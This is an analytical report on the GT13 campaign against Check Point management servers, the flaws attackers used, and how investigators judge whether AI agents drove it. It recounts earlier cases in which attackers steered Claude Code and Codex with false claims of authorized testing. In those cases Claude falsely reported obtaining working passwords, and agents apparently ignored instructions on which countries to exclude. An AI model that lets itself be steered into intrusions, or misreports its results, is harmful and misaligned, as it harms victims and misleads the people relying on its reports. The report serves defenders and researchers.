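# The GT13 intrusions into Check Point management servers and the evidence that AI tools were used

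## What was reported, and the systems involved

GT13 is the security company GreyNoise's name for a series of intrusions into Check Point Security Management Servers, the central machines that organizations use to configure their Check Point firewalls. GreyNoise's *99 IPs but a C2 ain’t one*, a blog post of 23 November 2026 by the researcher Steve Miller, reported that one unidentified attacker controlled 24 of these servers at 22 organizations. GreyNoise suspects, but has not shown, that the attacker used AI agents, which are language models that choose successive steps towards a goal and use tools to carry them out. Its evidence for AI use is its interpretation of the attacker's behavior, and the post reports no recovered prompts or model logs.

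GT13 stands for GreyNoise Threat 13. The label covers the infrastructure, tools and actions that GreyNoise linked in this campaign, and does not identify a known group. The victims had assets in 17 countries and territories, including Ireland and Vietnam, and worked in fields including mining and financial services. GreyNoise saw no focus on any region or industry, and says it has too little information to judge the attacker's motive or country.

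### The parts of a Check Point installation

A firewall sits between a network and the outside world and admits or blocks traffic according to rules. Check Point's *Welcome to Security Management*, the opening page of an administrator's guide, describes its firewall, the Security Gateway ("gateway"), as a device at the edge of the network. A separate machine, the Security Management Server ("management server"), stores the rules, sends them to the gateways and monitors security events. Administrators connect to it with a program called SmartConsole.

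A hypothetical wholesaler has offices in Lyon, Ghent and Turin, each with its own gateway, and one management server in Lyon that holds the rules for all three. To give an outside bookkeeper access to the accounts system, the administrator opens SmartConsole on a laptop, logs in to the management server, and adds a rule that admits the bookkeeper's address to that system only. The administrator then installs the new policy on all three gateways without having to log in to each one. The gateways enforce the policy and send their logs back to Lyon.

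This arrangement works only if the gateway in Turin can tell the real management server from an impostor. Check Point's *Secure Internal Communication (SIC)* describes how the two establish trust. The administrator enters the same one-time key on both machines, which use it to authenticate their first exchange. The internal certificate authority, a component of the management server that issues digital certificates, then signs a certificate for the gateway. Once the gateway has downloaded the certificate, the one-time key is no longer needed. The gateway can then communicate with any Check Point machine whose certificate comes from the same authority. Without that trust, it cannot receive policies from the server or exchange logs with it. The same authority also issues certificates that offices use to set up encrypted tunnels to one another, and certificates that individual users use to prove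 their identity.

An intruder who controls the Lyon server can therefore do a lot without breaking into anything else. The rules give a partial map of the company, showing which systems exist, which addresses may reach the accounts system, and where an exception for an outside supplier has left a gap. The intruder can also add a rule that lets an address of their choosing pass through the gateway in Ghent, as the bookkeeper's does.

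Copying the certificate authority's files could do longer-lasting damage. If the copy includes the usable signing key, the intruder can produce new certificates that the firm's Check Point machines are likely to accept. In its guide, Check Point tells administrators to reset trust when keys leak, which revokes the affected gateway's certificate and sends all gateways an updated list of revoked certificates. This deals with a stolen gateway certificate but does less against an intruder who has the authority's own key and can sign another.

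The intruder can also unload the security policy from a gateway, leaving it with no rules to enforce. GreyNoise notes that this would disable the firewall. In the network where GreyNoise watched GT13 most closely, the attacker's tasks included copying the firewall database and the certificate authority, making a new certificate and unloading policies.

Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit critical Check Point flaw to take over firewall management (CVE-2026-16232)* quotes a contributor to Check Point's user forum who warned that a flaw in this layer "can undermine the trust model of the entire security architecture". The contributor says the server also controls administrators' permissions, logging and monitoring. So an intruder in Lyon may be able to interfere with the records the firm would later use to investigate the break-in.

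### CVE numbers, CVSS scores and the KEV catalog

Reports on attacks like these identify software flaws by their CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. Each number is a unique name for one publicly known flaw, made up of a year and a serial number, and doesn't indicate how dangerous the flaw is. CVE-2026-16232, for example, is a login bypass that let outsiders enter a management server through SmartConsole with full administrator rights ("the SmartConsole flaw" from here on). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes the CVE program in *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. CISA sponsors the program, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation operates the center that runs it. Authorized bodies, which can be software makers, open-source projects or research groups, assign the numbers within their own areas. A published record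 needs a description and at least one public reference.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. A flaw scores higher if an attacker can reach it over a network, needs no account and no help from a user, and can then read, change or disable a lot. Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. The figure in news reports is usually the base score. It is the same whether a company exposes the affected server to the internet or keeps it behind several layers of protection, and whether or not anyone has used the flaw in an attack.

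CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog when the flaw has a CVE number, reliable evidence shows that attackers have exploited it, and there is a clear remedy, usually an update from the vendor. Failed attempts count as exploitation, as do successful attacks on a honeypot, a decoy system that defenders set up to catch intruders. Scanning for vulnerable machines and publishing demonstration code do not count.

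Attackers may exploit one critical flaw in a product and not another. In July 2026 Check Point released updates that fixed the SmartConsole flaw and another critical flaw in the management server, CVE-2026-62144. Help Net Security reported that attackers were already exploiting the SmartConsole flaw, which CISA had added to the catalog, but said it knew of no active exploitation of CVE-2026-62144.

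A listing is legally binding only on US federal civilian agencies, though CISA urges everyone to follow it. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 directive that created the catalog, required those agencies to fix listed flaws by set deadlines. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued a successor, Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which bases the urgency of a fix on whether the flaw is in the catalog, whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control they gain from it. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* puts the shortest deadline at three days. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timelines, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

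The directive also requires agencies, in certain cases, to check whether an intruder got in before they installed the update. For the SmartConsole flaw, CISA required both the update and the check by 25 July. The check matters because the update does not remove an intruder who is already inside with a copied certificate or their own account. According to the Wiley alert, CISA's guidance does not address flaws that attackers exploit before the catalog includes them.

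### How GreyNoise sees attacks

GreyNoise's evidence comes from its Global Observation Grid, a worldwide network of sensors, and much of the uncertainty about GT13 follows from this. The sensors are systems on infrastructure GreyNoise controls, built to attract scanning and break-in attempts. The company accepts the comparison with honeypots but says the word fails to convey the network's variety and scale. Nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to these systems, so almost any visitor is suspicious. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild*, about an attack on print-management software in August 2026, says the advantage is that the company can study attackers' tools and methods directly, without waiting for a victim to investigate.

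GreyNoise says it combines data from its sensors with "additional novel sources and methods", which it does not name. Most of what it describes in the GT13 case passed through or was stored on one hijacked file server, the relay server, which the attacker used to reach the Check Point machines. GreyNoise does not say whether the relay server was one of its own sensors. The record is detailed enough to fit a sensor, with commands timed to the second and copies of the attacker's scripts, but other explanations are possible.

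Suppose the attacker controls the dental wholesaler's management server through such a relay. An observer at the relay can see commands go out and files come back, record when each one passed, and read any tool the attacker stores there. If the attacker uses the same relay against other companies, the observer can also connect the break-ins, while each victim would have seen only its own or not noticed it at all. GreyNoise identified many of GT13's victims this way, from addresses in files that arrived on the relay server.

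The same observer can see inside the Lyon network only what the attacker's own output describes. It cannot tell whether the intruder left a hidden account in Turin months earlier, or whether commands are also reaching Lyon by another route. GreyNoise likewise could not determine when or how GT13 first entered the Check Point servers, because the attacker already had access before taking over the relay server. On 26 October, GreyNoise saw 24 management servers return the results of a task but had not seen the order for it, so it concluded that the order came from another part of the attacker's infrastructure. GreyNoise's view of the campaign ended around 2 November, but it expects that the intrusions have continued.

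The most serious gap in the evidence about AI use is the lack of data from the attacker's own machines. If a language model chose GT13's commands, the prompts and replies passed between those machines and wherever the model ran, and a sensor at the receiving end would record only the finished command. Investigators have sometimes recovered the prompts as well. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) describes break-ins at nine Mexican government agencies, after which researchers recovered material from the attacker's rented servers, including a record of 1,088 prompts and the 5,317 commands that AI executed in response. A company that runs a model can also see what its users ask for. GreyNoise has published no records about GT13 from the attacker's machines or from a model provider.

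### What "AI-driven" can mean

The phrase "AI-driven" comes from The Hacker News' headline *Hackers Compromise 24 Check Point Management Servers in Suspected AI-Driven Attack Campaign* (2026). Other reporters covering the same blog post used different terms, including Jones (2026), in *AI-enabled campaign targets Check Point Security Management servers*, and Arghire (2026), in *Check Point Security Management Servers Hacked in AI-Assisted Campaign*. Paganini (2026), in *GT13*, wrote of a "likely AI-assisted campaign". None of these labels specifies what the AI is supposed to have done, and there are at least three possibilities.

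An attacker can use a language model to write tools and still conduct the attack personally. For example, an attacker with access to fifty management servers might want the firewall rules from each. The attacker could ask a model to write a script that downloads the rules, then run it against the server in Lyon, read the output and decide what to do next.

The attacker may instead use scripted automation, a program that runs steps fixed in advance, with no model making choices while it runs. The program performs the same task at each of the fifty addresses and saves the results. It runs the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. If the server in Lyon returns an error that the programmer did not foresee, the program records the error and moves on to the next address, or stops.

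When an attacker uses an AI agent, the model keeps working during the attack. A surrounding program, often called a harness, gives the model a goal and a set of tools, runs the command the model proposes, returns the output and repeats the cycle. An agent that met the error in Lyon could read the message, guess at a cause, write a different script and try again, even though nobody had planned for that problem.

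Real intrusions may combine scripts, agents and human direction. An agent can write a fixed script and run it against all fifty servers. A person can start an agent, then check on it every few hours and correct it. Check Point, which sells defenses against such attacks, describes intrusions "with AI handling the work between check-ins". The practical difference is how much human attention each victim requires. A script can send one task to 24 servers or to 2,400, but someone still has to read the results and find a way through each network, though agents could take over some of that reading.

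A script, a person and an AI agent can all produce commands that look identical to a sensor. High speed and a regular order are signs of automation, but attackers automated their work long before language models existed. Adapting to a surprise is evidence against a fixed script, though a script can contain prepared alternatives that look like adaptation from outside. People adapt as well, and GreyNoise did observe hands-on-keyboard activity, meaning commands that appeared to come from a person typing. To identify an agent from behavior alone, an observer has to find activity that is too flexible for a script and also too fast, too parallel or too strange for a person, which is hard to do when they see only part of the operation.

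GreyNoise believes that GT13 used language models and "agentic systems" for scanning, exploitation, tool development and automated interaction with the servers it had taken. A model that writes code is enough for tool development, and either a script or an agent could have carried out the automated interaction. Evidence for one of these uses does not establish the others. For example, proof that a model wrote one of GT13's scripts would not show who or what decided to run it.

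## August 2025 to August 2026: earlier attacks in which AI use was documented

In the year before GT13, investigators found evidence of AI use in the records of the company that runs the model, in files that the attacker left exposed, and in network traffic. GreyNoise suspects AI use in the GT13 case because of activity it saw in traffic and on the relay server, which can be compared with the evidence from the earlier cases.

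### The model provider's records

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who stole data from organizations and threatened to publish it unless they paid. The criminal used Claude Code, a tool in which Anthropic's AI model Claude writes programs and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic says the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

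Claude looked for ways into networks, helped during the break-ins, sorted the stolen files and read victims' financial records to work out how much each might pay. It also drafted the ransom notes, with demands generally between $75,000 and $500,000. The criminal gave Claude standing instructions with preferred methods and a false story about authorized security testing. Anthropic said in August that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to take. Three months later, it described the people in this operation as "very much in the loop", so its August account may overstate how much the criminal left to Claude.

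Anthropic published almost none of the underlying evidence. It included a set of instructions, session summaries and ransom notes, but labeled them "simulated". It banned the accounts and gave technical details to partners, while outside readers have to rely on what the company says.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation with much less human involvement. Anthropic detected it in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

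The attackers had built software around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the software divided the attack into small tasks and assigned them to several instances of Claude. The instances examined the target's systems, found weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data they took. People approved the move from examining systems to breaking into them, the use of the passwords, and the final choice of data to remove. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

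Anthropic based that estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of requests. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. The amount of data going in also differed widely from the amount of text coming out, which Anthropic took as a sign that Claude was analyzing stolen files rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

High speed is better evidence here than it would be in a victim's logs, because Anthropic was measuring the use of a language model. A conventional script that sends ready-made commands to victims would not appear in Anthropic's records. But speed doesn't show who chose the next step. The harness kept track of the attack and moved it from one phase to the next, so ordinary programming partly directed the attack. Anthropic also doesn't explain whether its figure of 80 to 90 percent is a share of requests, hours or tasks. The day after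 publication, Anthropic corrected its web summary of the report, which had given the speed as thousands of requests per second.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a more modest description in an interview for CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said that people had built the harness and that this was the hardest part. He thought the operation would have taken a team of about ten without AI, but called it "not fully automatic or fully agentic". Klein also used the logs to support the attribution to China, because the operators mostly kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

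Provider records also contain the model's own claims, which can be false. Claude sometimes told its operators that it had obtained passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery. A victim count based on such messages alone would be too high. This may be one reason Anthropic distinguishes between the 30 targets and the few break-ins it could confirm.

### The dispute over the November report

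Critics objected almost at once that outsiders could not check any of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report had no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as addresses and file fingerprints that defenders use to recognize an attacker. He added that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing defenses could detect them. The Stack quoted a consultant who rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer, a security news site, quoted another researcher, Daniel Card, who dismissed it as "marketing guff". The site also asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of the same article in the AI Incident Database.

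Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. He told CyberScoop that the company did not want to release the indicators to the public.

That answers only part of Beaumont's complaint, and it doesn't address the question raised by Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA. Easterly credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had really accelerated and which ones standard tools could have done. She asked for prompts, code samples and failures. Indicators would have let a company confirm from its own logs that someone had attacked it from a given address, but not that a model chose the commands. Prompts and failures could have shown that, but Anthropic released neither.

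Anthropic has since released more technical detail. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, provides indicators of compromise for a Russian espionage operation. The report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO. Anthropic now says that the method it described in November 2025 has spread to every type of attacker it investigates, from state services to lone individuals.

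In one of the new cases, criminals stole a key to a victim's AI account and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In the provider's records, that activity would at first appear to come from the victim. Anthropic also acknowledges that it sees only the use of Claude, so it cannot tell what an attacker asked a rival's model. If attackers run a model on their own hardware, no provider has a record.

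### Files the attacker left exposed

Some attackers have mistakenly left their working files where investigators could read them. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, an attacker got into more than 600 of Fortinet's FortiGate firewalls in more than 55 countries. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), which Cybersecurity Dive dates to 20 February, describes the attacker as a Russian-speaking person or small group who probably wanted money. The attacker got in through weak passwords and management pages open to the internet, without exploiting any software flaw.

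Amazon's researchers found a publicly accessible server on which the attacker kept tools, victims' configurations, notes in Russian and AI-written attack plans. The plans contained step-by-step instructions, time estimates and expected success rates. The researchers concluded that the attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one as the main tool for planning and programming and the other for extra help inside particular networks. In one case the attacker gave a model a full map of a victim's internal network, with working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines.

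Such a request is direct evidence of AI use. Amazon's conclusion about the attacker's tools depends more on interpretation. The code had comments that only repeated function names, used elaborate formatting around simple logic, and tended to fail on unusual input. A hurried beginner could write code like that too. Amazon's second reason is that one person or a very small group had produced a range of tools that would normally suggest a well-funded development team. The code's style and the range of tools together make a reasonable case for AI authorship, though neither would be enough alone.

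The same files show that AI supplied accurate commands, but when a victim's network differed from the plan, the attacker often could not adapt and moved on to an easier target. The notes record repeated failures against systems that their owners had updated or closed off. AWS documents extensive use of AI for planning, programming and reporting, but it describes a person of limited skill carrying out much of the work, not an agent running the intrusions by itself.

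Other investigators have recovered the conversations with the model as well. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an attacker who hijacked a server and installed Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on it. The server's owner copied the attacker's working directory before cleaning the machine. Because the agents had run there, the copy held complete session logs, with the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used and the model's written reasoning. These logs contain nearly as much as a provider would see, and victims and outside researchers can examine them without the provider's permission.

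Finds like this may be becoming more common. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Cisco's research group Talos studied prompt histories that attackers had accidentally exposed from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. But investigators have only what the attacker happened to leave. When the security company HiddenLayer analyzed files that an AI agent left behind in another intrusion, it had data from only one day of a longer incident. Such files also come disproportionately from careless attackers, so they may give a poor picture of how skilled attackers use AI.

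### The PaperCut attacks

An unusually detailed set of exposed files comes from attacks on PaperCut, software that organizations use to manage printing. Its maker published a security advisory about flaws in the software on 27 August 2026. Four days later an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, began developing an exploit for them. *Agents Gone Wild* (GreyNoise, 2026) reports that the attacker went from an empty workspace to a first real victim in just under four hours. The main wave of attacks followed the next morning.

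GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised PaperCut installations at 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Education accounted for 204 of the installations, which GreyNoise thinks reflects who buys PaperCut. The attacker gained administrator control over the wider network at only 12 organizations.

GreyNoise says the attacker used "hundreds of AI Agents". They ran in OpenAI's Codex, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek instead of OpenAI's own. The evidence in the post is mainly a timeline of the attacker's work. For example, at 16:04 UTC on the first day, the software prompted the attacker for permission to continue, and the next day it found and fixed a bug automatically.

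That entry fits GreyNoise's account well, because coding agents routinely stop to ask for permission. Much of the timeline covers preparations on the attacker's own machines, which suggests that GreyNoise could see activity there and not just attacks on its sensors. The post, a summary of a longer report on GreyNoise's research blog, does not explain how GreyNoise gained that view, identified the model or counted the agents.

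Blackpoint Cyber also found this campaign, after stopping an attack on a PaperCut server. It traced the attack to the same address that GreyNoise names and found an open directory there. Its report, *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* (2026), describes dated notes for continuing the work from one session to the next. They listed what was finished, what was blocked and what to try next. Several were written from the point of view of an assistant. One mentioned material "requested by user", and another a long scan "interrupted by user". The attacker's environment also contained two programs made for AI agents, one that stores their memory between sessions and one that coordinates their work.

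Blackpoint classes the program that could attack up to 200 targets at once as ordinary automation, along with the filters that sorted targets by country and the scripts that retried failures. It sees AI assistance in the surrounding work of interpreting failures, changing the code and deciding which targets to try again. Notes in one file, for example, grouped 291 failed attempts by cause so that the next run could deal with each problem separately.

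The two companies differ in emphasis. GreyNoise told SC Media that the "overwhelming majority" of tasks were autonomous, with a handful of apparent human interruptions. Blackpoint writes that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation", and that the files neither identify the model behind every change nor show that the model made every decision. Both can be right if a person picked the software to attack and the countries to spare, and an agent then completed a thousand small steps. Nearly all the tasks would be autonomous, but the person would still have made the most important choices. People also limited the pace, as the attacker left some victims untouched for days after the first break-in.

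The title of GreyNoise's report refers to an apparent failure of control. The attacker had a list of 28 countries to avoid, yet 20 of the 440 compromised installations were in countries on it. GreyNoise attributes this to agents that deviated from their instructions, but says it does not know why they did. Blackpoint's files show that the exclusions changed during the campaign, and include a later instruction for the software to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 installations. An agent may have ignored the list, but an inconsistent list or a faulty filter could have had the same result.

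### Traces in network traffic

The PaperCut attacker broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. Blackpoint's files show that a conventional program could attack 200 targets in parallel, so this speed is not evidence that many agents were at work. An agent may have written that program, started it and repaired it between runs, but the speed is not evidence of that either.

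AI use can also be hard to see in network traffic. The FortiGate attacker relied on AI in every phase, but ran widely available tools against easy targets and gave up when those tools failed. To a victim, this would have looked much like the mass scanning that criminals did before language models existed. Amazon warns that security professionals use the same tools, so their presence alone does not prove an attack. Amazon would have had little reason to mention AI without the files on the attacker's server.

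More useful evidence of an AI agent is a response to failure that is too varied for a script and too quick for a person. For example, an attacker might try the same command on forty servers, have it fail on nine for four different reasons, and within two minutes send each of the nine a new command suited to its error. Records of several such episodes would support a fair argument that an agent was involved, but would not show which model it was or what a person had told it to do.

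Network traffic and victims' logs are better evidence of whether a break-in happened than the files on an attacker's server. Those files can be wrong, as Claude was about its passwords. Blackpoint Cyber found that the PaperCut software recorded successes before any connection to the victim had opened, until a later version corrected the check. A log from the victim's machine can expose such a false success. Matching the log by time with a prompt from the attacker's files or the provider's records could also tie a particular instruction to a particular break-in.

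## July to September 2026: the login flaw and other attacks on Check Point servers

Attackers were already using the SmartConsole flaw when Check Point's *Security Advisory* (2026) came out on 22 July, making it a zero-day, a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. The PaperCut attacker, by contrast, began writing an exploit only after the software's maker had warned its customers. Check Point had found the SmartConsole flaw, along with others, in a routine internal review, and then discovered that someone had been using it against customers. It released the fix under what it calls its Frontier AI Readiness Program, but doesn't say whether AI helped to find the flaw or whether the attackers used AI.

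### What the flaw allowed

The flaw was in how the management server handled SmartConsole logins. An attacker with no account could obtain an application login token, which stands in for a password, and use it to log in with full administrator rights, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2026-16232* (2026). Check Point rated the flaw 9.3 and CISA rated it 9.1, both critical scores.

*CVE-2026-16232* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, lists two conditions for an attack from outside. The attacker had to be able to reach the management server over the internet, and the owner had to have left Trusted Clients unrestricted. Trusted Clients is the list of addresses from which administrators may log in with SmartConsole. If the wholesaler's list contained only the address of the administrator's office, an attack from a rented server elsewhere would fail even though the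 Lyon machine was online.

Check Point called this "a very specific configuration", which may have led some owners to think they could delay the update. Rapid7 describes the first condition more broadly, as network access to the server. On that description, an intruder who had taken over a laptop in the Lyon office could use the flaw against a management server that nobody outside the network could reach, provided Trusted Clients admitted the laptop. In *CVE-2026-16232*, the user-forum post that Help Net Security quoted, WiliRGasparetto urged owners of unexposed servers to install the update too, because network restrictions leave the faulty code in place.

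VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploited flaws, found more than 5,500 potentially affected systems online at the end of July. It did not report how many already had the update or a restricted Trusted Clients list, so the number open to attack was probably lower.

### Attacks before the disclosure

Check Point said attackers had used the flaw against "a handful of customers" and that it had notified them all. It did not give an exact number or name the victims or attackers. Its count includes only the break-ins it knew about, and an intruder who logs in with valid administrator rights is easy to overlook. SecurityWeek's *New Check Point Zero-Day Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* noted that the Qilin ransomware group had recently targeted Check Point appliances, but reported no evidence that Qilin was behind these attacks.

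The advisory also does not date the first attack. Xavier Bellekens, who runs Lupovis, a company that sets up decoy systems, told Help Net Security that its decoys had recorded what looked like automated exploitation on 29 April, twelve weeks before the disclosure. An attacker had tried to log in and immediately requested a list of the gateways the server controlled. Bellekens classed the requests as attempted attacks rather than scanning because they were of a kind that would trigger the faulty code and matched the attack method researchers later published.

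Lupovis made this match in hindsight and could not tell whether the attacker was using the SmartConsole flaw or CVE-2026-62144, the other critical flaw in the July update. Check Point says it knows of no attacks that used CVE-2026-62144. The attempt was on a decoy, so it does not show that anyone broke into a real server that day. But if Bellekens is right, attackers had at least twelve weeks before any customer could install a fix, and an owner who searched only the logs from July would have missed most of that period.

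### The July update

Check Point delivered the fix in "jumbo hotfixes", large packages of updates that it numbers by "take". According to Rapid7, the fix is in Take 36 for version R82.10, Take 118 for R82 and Take 158 for R81.20. Older versions back to R77.30 also had the flaw, but Rapid7 found no fix for them. When a forum user asked about R81.10, WiliRGasparetto knew of no update or release date and suggested opening a support case. Customers of Smart-1 Cloud, Check Point's hosted management service, were already protected.

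The published version lists differ on whether Takes 36, 118 and 158 are vulnerable. The NVD entry counts them as vulnerable, while Rapid7 and Beazley Security's *Critical Check Point Security Management Vulnerabilities Under Active Exploitation* (2026) list them as the repaired releases. The difference stopped mattering in practice in September, when another flaw forced all these servers to move to a later take.

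The same hotfix repaired two more flaws. CVE-2026-62144, which Check Point also scored at 9.3, let someone without an account run administrative commands on the management server and, from there, commands on the gateways. Restricting Trusted Clients also blocked this attack, according to Beazley Security. CVE-2026-62145, scored at 7.5, let an attacker who already had an account run commands as root, the account with unlimited rights over the machine. Read-only access to the Gaia Portal, the web page for managing the operating system on Check Point machines, was enough.

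Check Point published six internet addresses seen in attacks on the SmartConsole flaw. Beazley Security advised administrators to search the audit log for application-token logins involving any of them. A match was reason to investigate, but Check Point warned that a server with no matches could still have been compromised. Attackers can easily change addresses, and Arghire counts 99 in the GT13 campaign alone. WiliRGasparetto therefore advised reviewing all recent activity by administrators and tokens, and every change to the rules, regardless of the address it came from.

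CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on the day of the disclosure, with the three-day deadline. According to SecurityWeek, it was the third Check Point flaw in the catalog, after one from 2024 and one that attackers had exploited in May 2026. In the NVD entry, CISA instructed agencies to stop using the product if no mitigation was available. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Check Point security advisory (AV26-735)* (2026) repeated the warning and reported the listing by 23 July.

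### When attack code became public

Once a vendor releases an update, anyone who can obtain it can compare the new code with the old and work out what changed. VulnCheck had written its own exploit by 31 July. (It dates the disclosure to 19 July, but Check Point and the NVD entry both give 22 July.)

Rapid7 published a full technical analysis on 28 July. Help Net Security reported that by 30 July Rapid7 had also released a script for checking whether a server still had the flaw, which worked by demonstrating the attack. Attack code was therefore public within eight days of the disclosure.

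A more convenient version followed within a month. Rapid7's *Metasploit Wrap Up* (2026), the 28 August release notes for Metasploit, lists a new exploit module for the SmartConsole flaw. Metasploit is a widely used security testing toolkit that criminals also use. Its users pick a ready-made module and enter a target. Metasploit's developers work in the open, so others may have been able to read the module's code before the release.

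How much skill an attacker needed depended on the date. Before 22 July, an attacker had to discover the flaw or get it from someone who had. In early August, a competent programmer could start from Rapid7's analysis and script. After 28 August, basic familiarity with Metasploit was enough to attempt the break-in, though finding suitable targets and using the access still took work.

GreyNoise's observations of GT13 begin on 2 October, five weeks after the Metasploit module came out. An attacker who first used the flaw then could have got in without unusual skill or a language model. A break-in before 22 July would suggest a more capable attacker, or one with better suppliers, but how GT13 first got in is still disputed. The module's availability is not evidence against AI use, since an AI agent can also run Metasploit.

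### The September flaws

Check Point disclosed four more critical flaws in September, three of which affected management servers. It scored all four at 9.8.

| Flaw | Fix released | Products affected | Attacks reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-85102 | 9 September | Gateways | Attempts from 12 September |
| CVE-2026-85103 | 9 September | Gateways and management servers | None |
| CVE-2026-91843 | 16 September | Management and log servers | None |
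| CVE-2026-93616 | 22 September | Management, log and event servers | A handful, on 23 July |

The flaws of 9 September concerned the certificates that Check Point products use to set up VPNs, which are encrypted connections that link offices to each other or remote workers to an office. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Check Point Products* (2026), an advisory from the EU institutions' security team, warned that an outsider could use either flaw to run code on an affected machine. Check Point had found both flaws itself and at first knew of no attacks that used them.

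That changed within days for CVE-2026-85102. *Attackers hit Check Point Management Servers and Spark firewalls* (Zorz, 2026) reported a wave of attempts against Spark, Check Point's line of firewalls for small businesses, by attackers who hid behind VPN services and proxies. Check Point did not say whether any attempts had succeeded. The flaw is in the gateway, so exploiting it would not directly give an attacker control of the management server.

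CVE-2026-91843, which the press reported on 17 September, is easy to confuse with the SmartConsole flaw. The Hacker News' *Critical Check Point Management Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code as Root* (2026) describes it as another login flaw that an attacker could exploit without an account. It also depended on the Trusted Clients setting, according to a summary in *Check Point*, The Hacker News' running list of stories on the company.

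They are nevertheless two separate flaws. The SmartConsole flaw gave an outsider a valid administrator login. CVE-2026-91843 is a memory error in which overlong input is written past the end of the space reserved for it, and an attacker could use it to run code as root without logging in. Check Point fixed it with a separate update and had no indication that anyone had exploited it.

CVE-2026-93616 was the only September flaw that attackers had definitely used against management servers. The server's web service did not properly limit which files and folders a request could reach, so an outsider could place scripts on the server and run them. The Hacker News' *Check Point Warns of Management Server Zero-Day Exploited in Targeted Attacks* (2026) reported that Check Point had traced a handful of targeted attacks to 23 July. The company did not identify the victims or the attackers, or say what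 the attackers did once inside.

23 July was the day after Check Point released the SmartConsole fix. Attackers who had just lost one way in may have switched to another they had kept in reserve. Or Check Point's investigators may have been looking unusually closely at traffic from that week and found an unrelated attacker. Nothing Check Point has published shows whether either explanation is correct.

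The July hotfix did not protect servers against these attacks. Even a server that received it immediately would have stayed vulnerable for the rest of the summer. CrowdSec's *Check Point Management Server Takeover (CVE-2026-93616)* (2026) counts 61 days between the attacks and the eventual fix. Zorz reports a workaround that would have kept out attackers on the internet, which was to let only trusted internal addresses reach the server. Owners who had done this in July because of the SmartConsole flaw therefore had some protection against the flaw used in these attacks before they knew about it.

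CISA added CVE-2026-93616 and CVE-2026-85102 to the KEV catalog on 22 September, and gave federal agencies until 25 September to deal with CVE-2026-93616. The security-testing company Bishop Fox reproduced the CVE-2026-93616 attack on its own servers and released a tool on 1 October that checks for the fix. CrowdSec knew of no public exploit code as of 16 November. An attacker who used CVE-2026-93616 in October would therefore have had to develop an exploit or obtain one privately, which would have taken more skill or help than using the SmartConsole flaw that month.

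CrowdSec also recorded requests matching CVE-2026-93616 from 956 internet addresses between 21 October and 16 November. Most of the addresses belonged to Amazon servers in Ireland. Signals from Ireland fell from about 55 a day on weekdays to between four and eight on Sundays. CrowdSec thinks someone was checking which servers still lacked the fix, although its tracker labels the activity "Active Exploitation". Scanning of this kind would not count as exploitation under CISA's definition, and the figures do not show that anyone broke into a server that autumn.

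No source found so far links any of the September flaws to GT13. The timing would have allowed GT13 to exploit CVE-2026-93616, which had no fix until ten days before GreyNoise's observations begin, but the same is true of every attacker active that summer.

### Why an update does not remove an intruder

An update replaces the faulty code and leaves the rest of the server unchanged, including anything an intruder has added. Suppose an intruder uses the SmartConsole flaw to enter the Lyon server on 10 July and, with full administrator rights, creates a new administrator account named after the firm's IT supplier. On 22 July the real administrator installs the hotfix, and the login bypass stops working. The intruder can still log in with the new account's password.

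If the administrator also restricts Trusted Clients, the intruder can no longer log in from an outside address. But the intruder has had twelve days to prepare for that, for example by taking over a computer in the Lyon office with an allowed address. Any rule the intruder added to the gateway in Ghent stays in force until someone notices and deletes it. If the intruder has copied the internal certificate authority's signing key, updating the server will not affect the copy.

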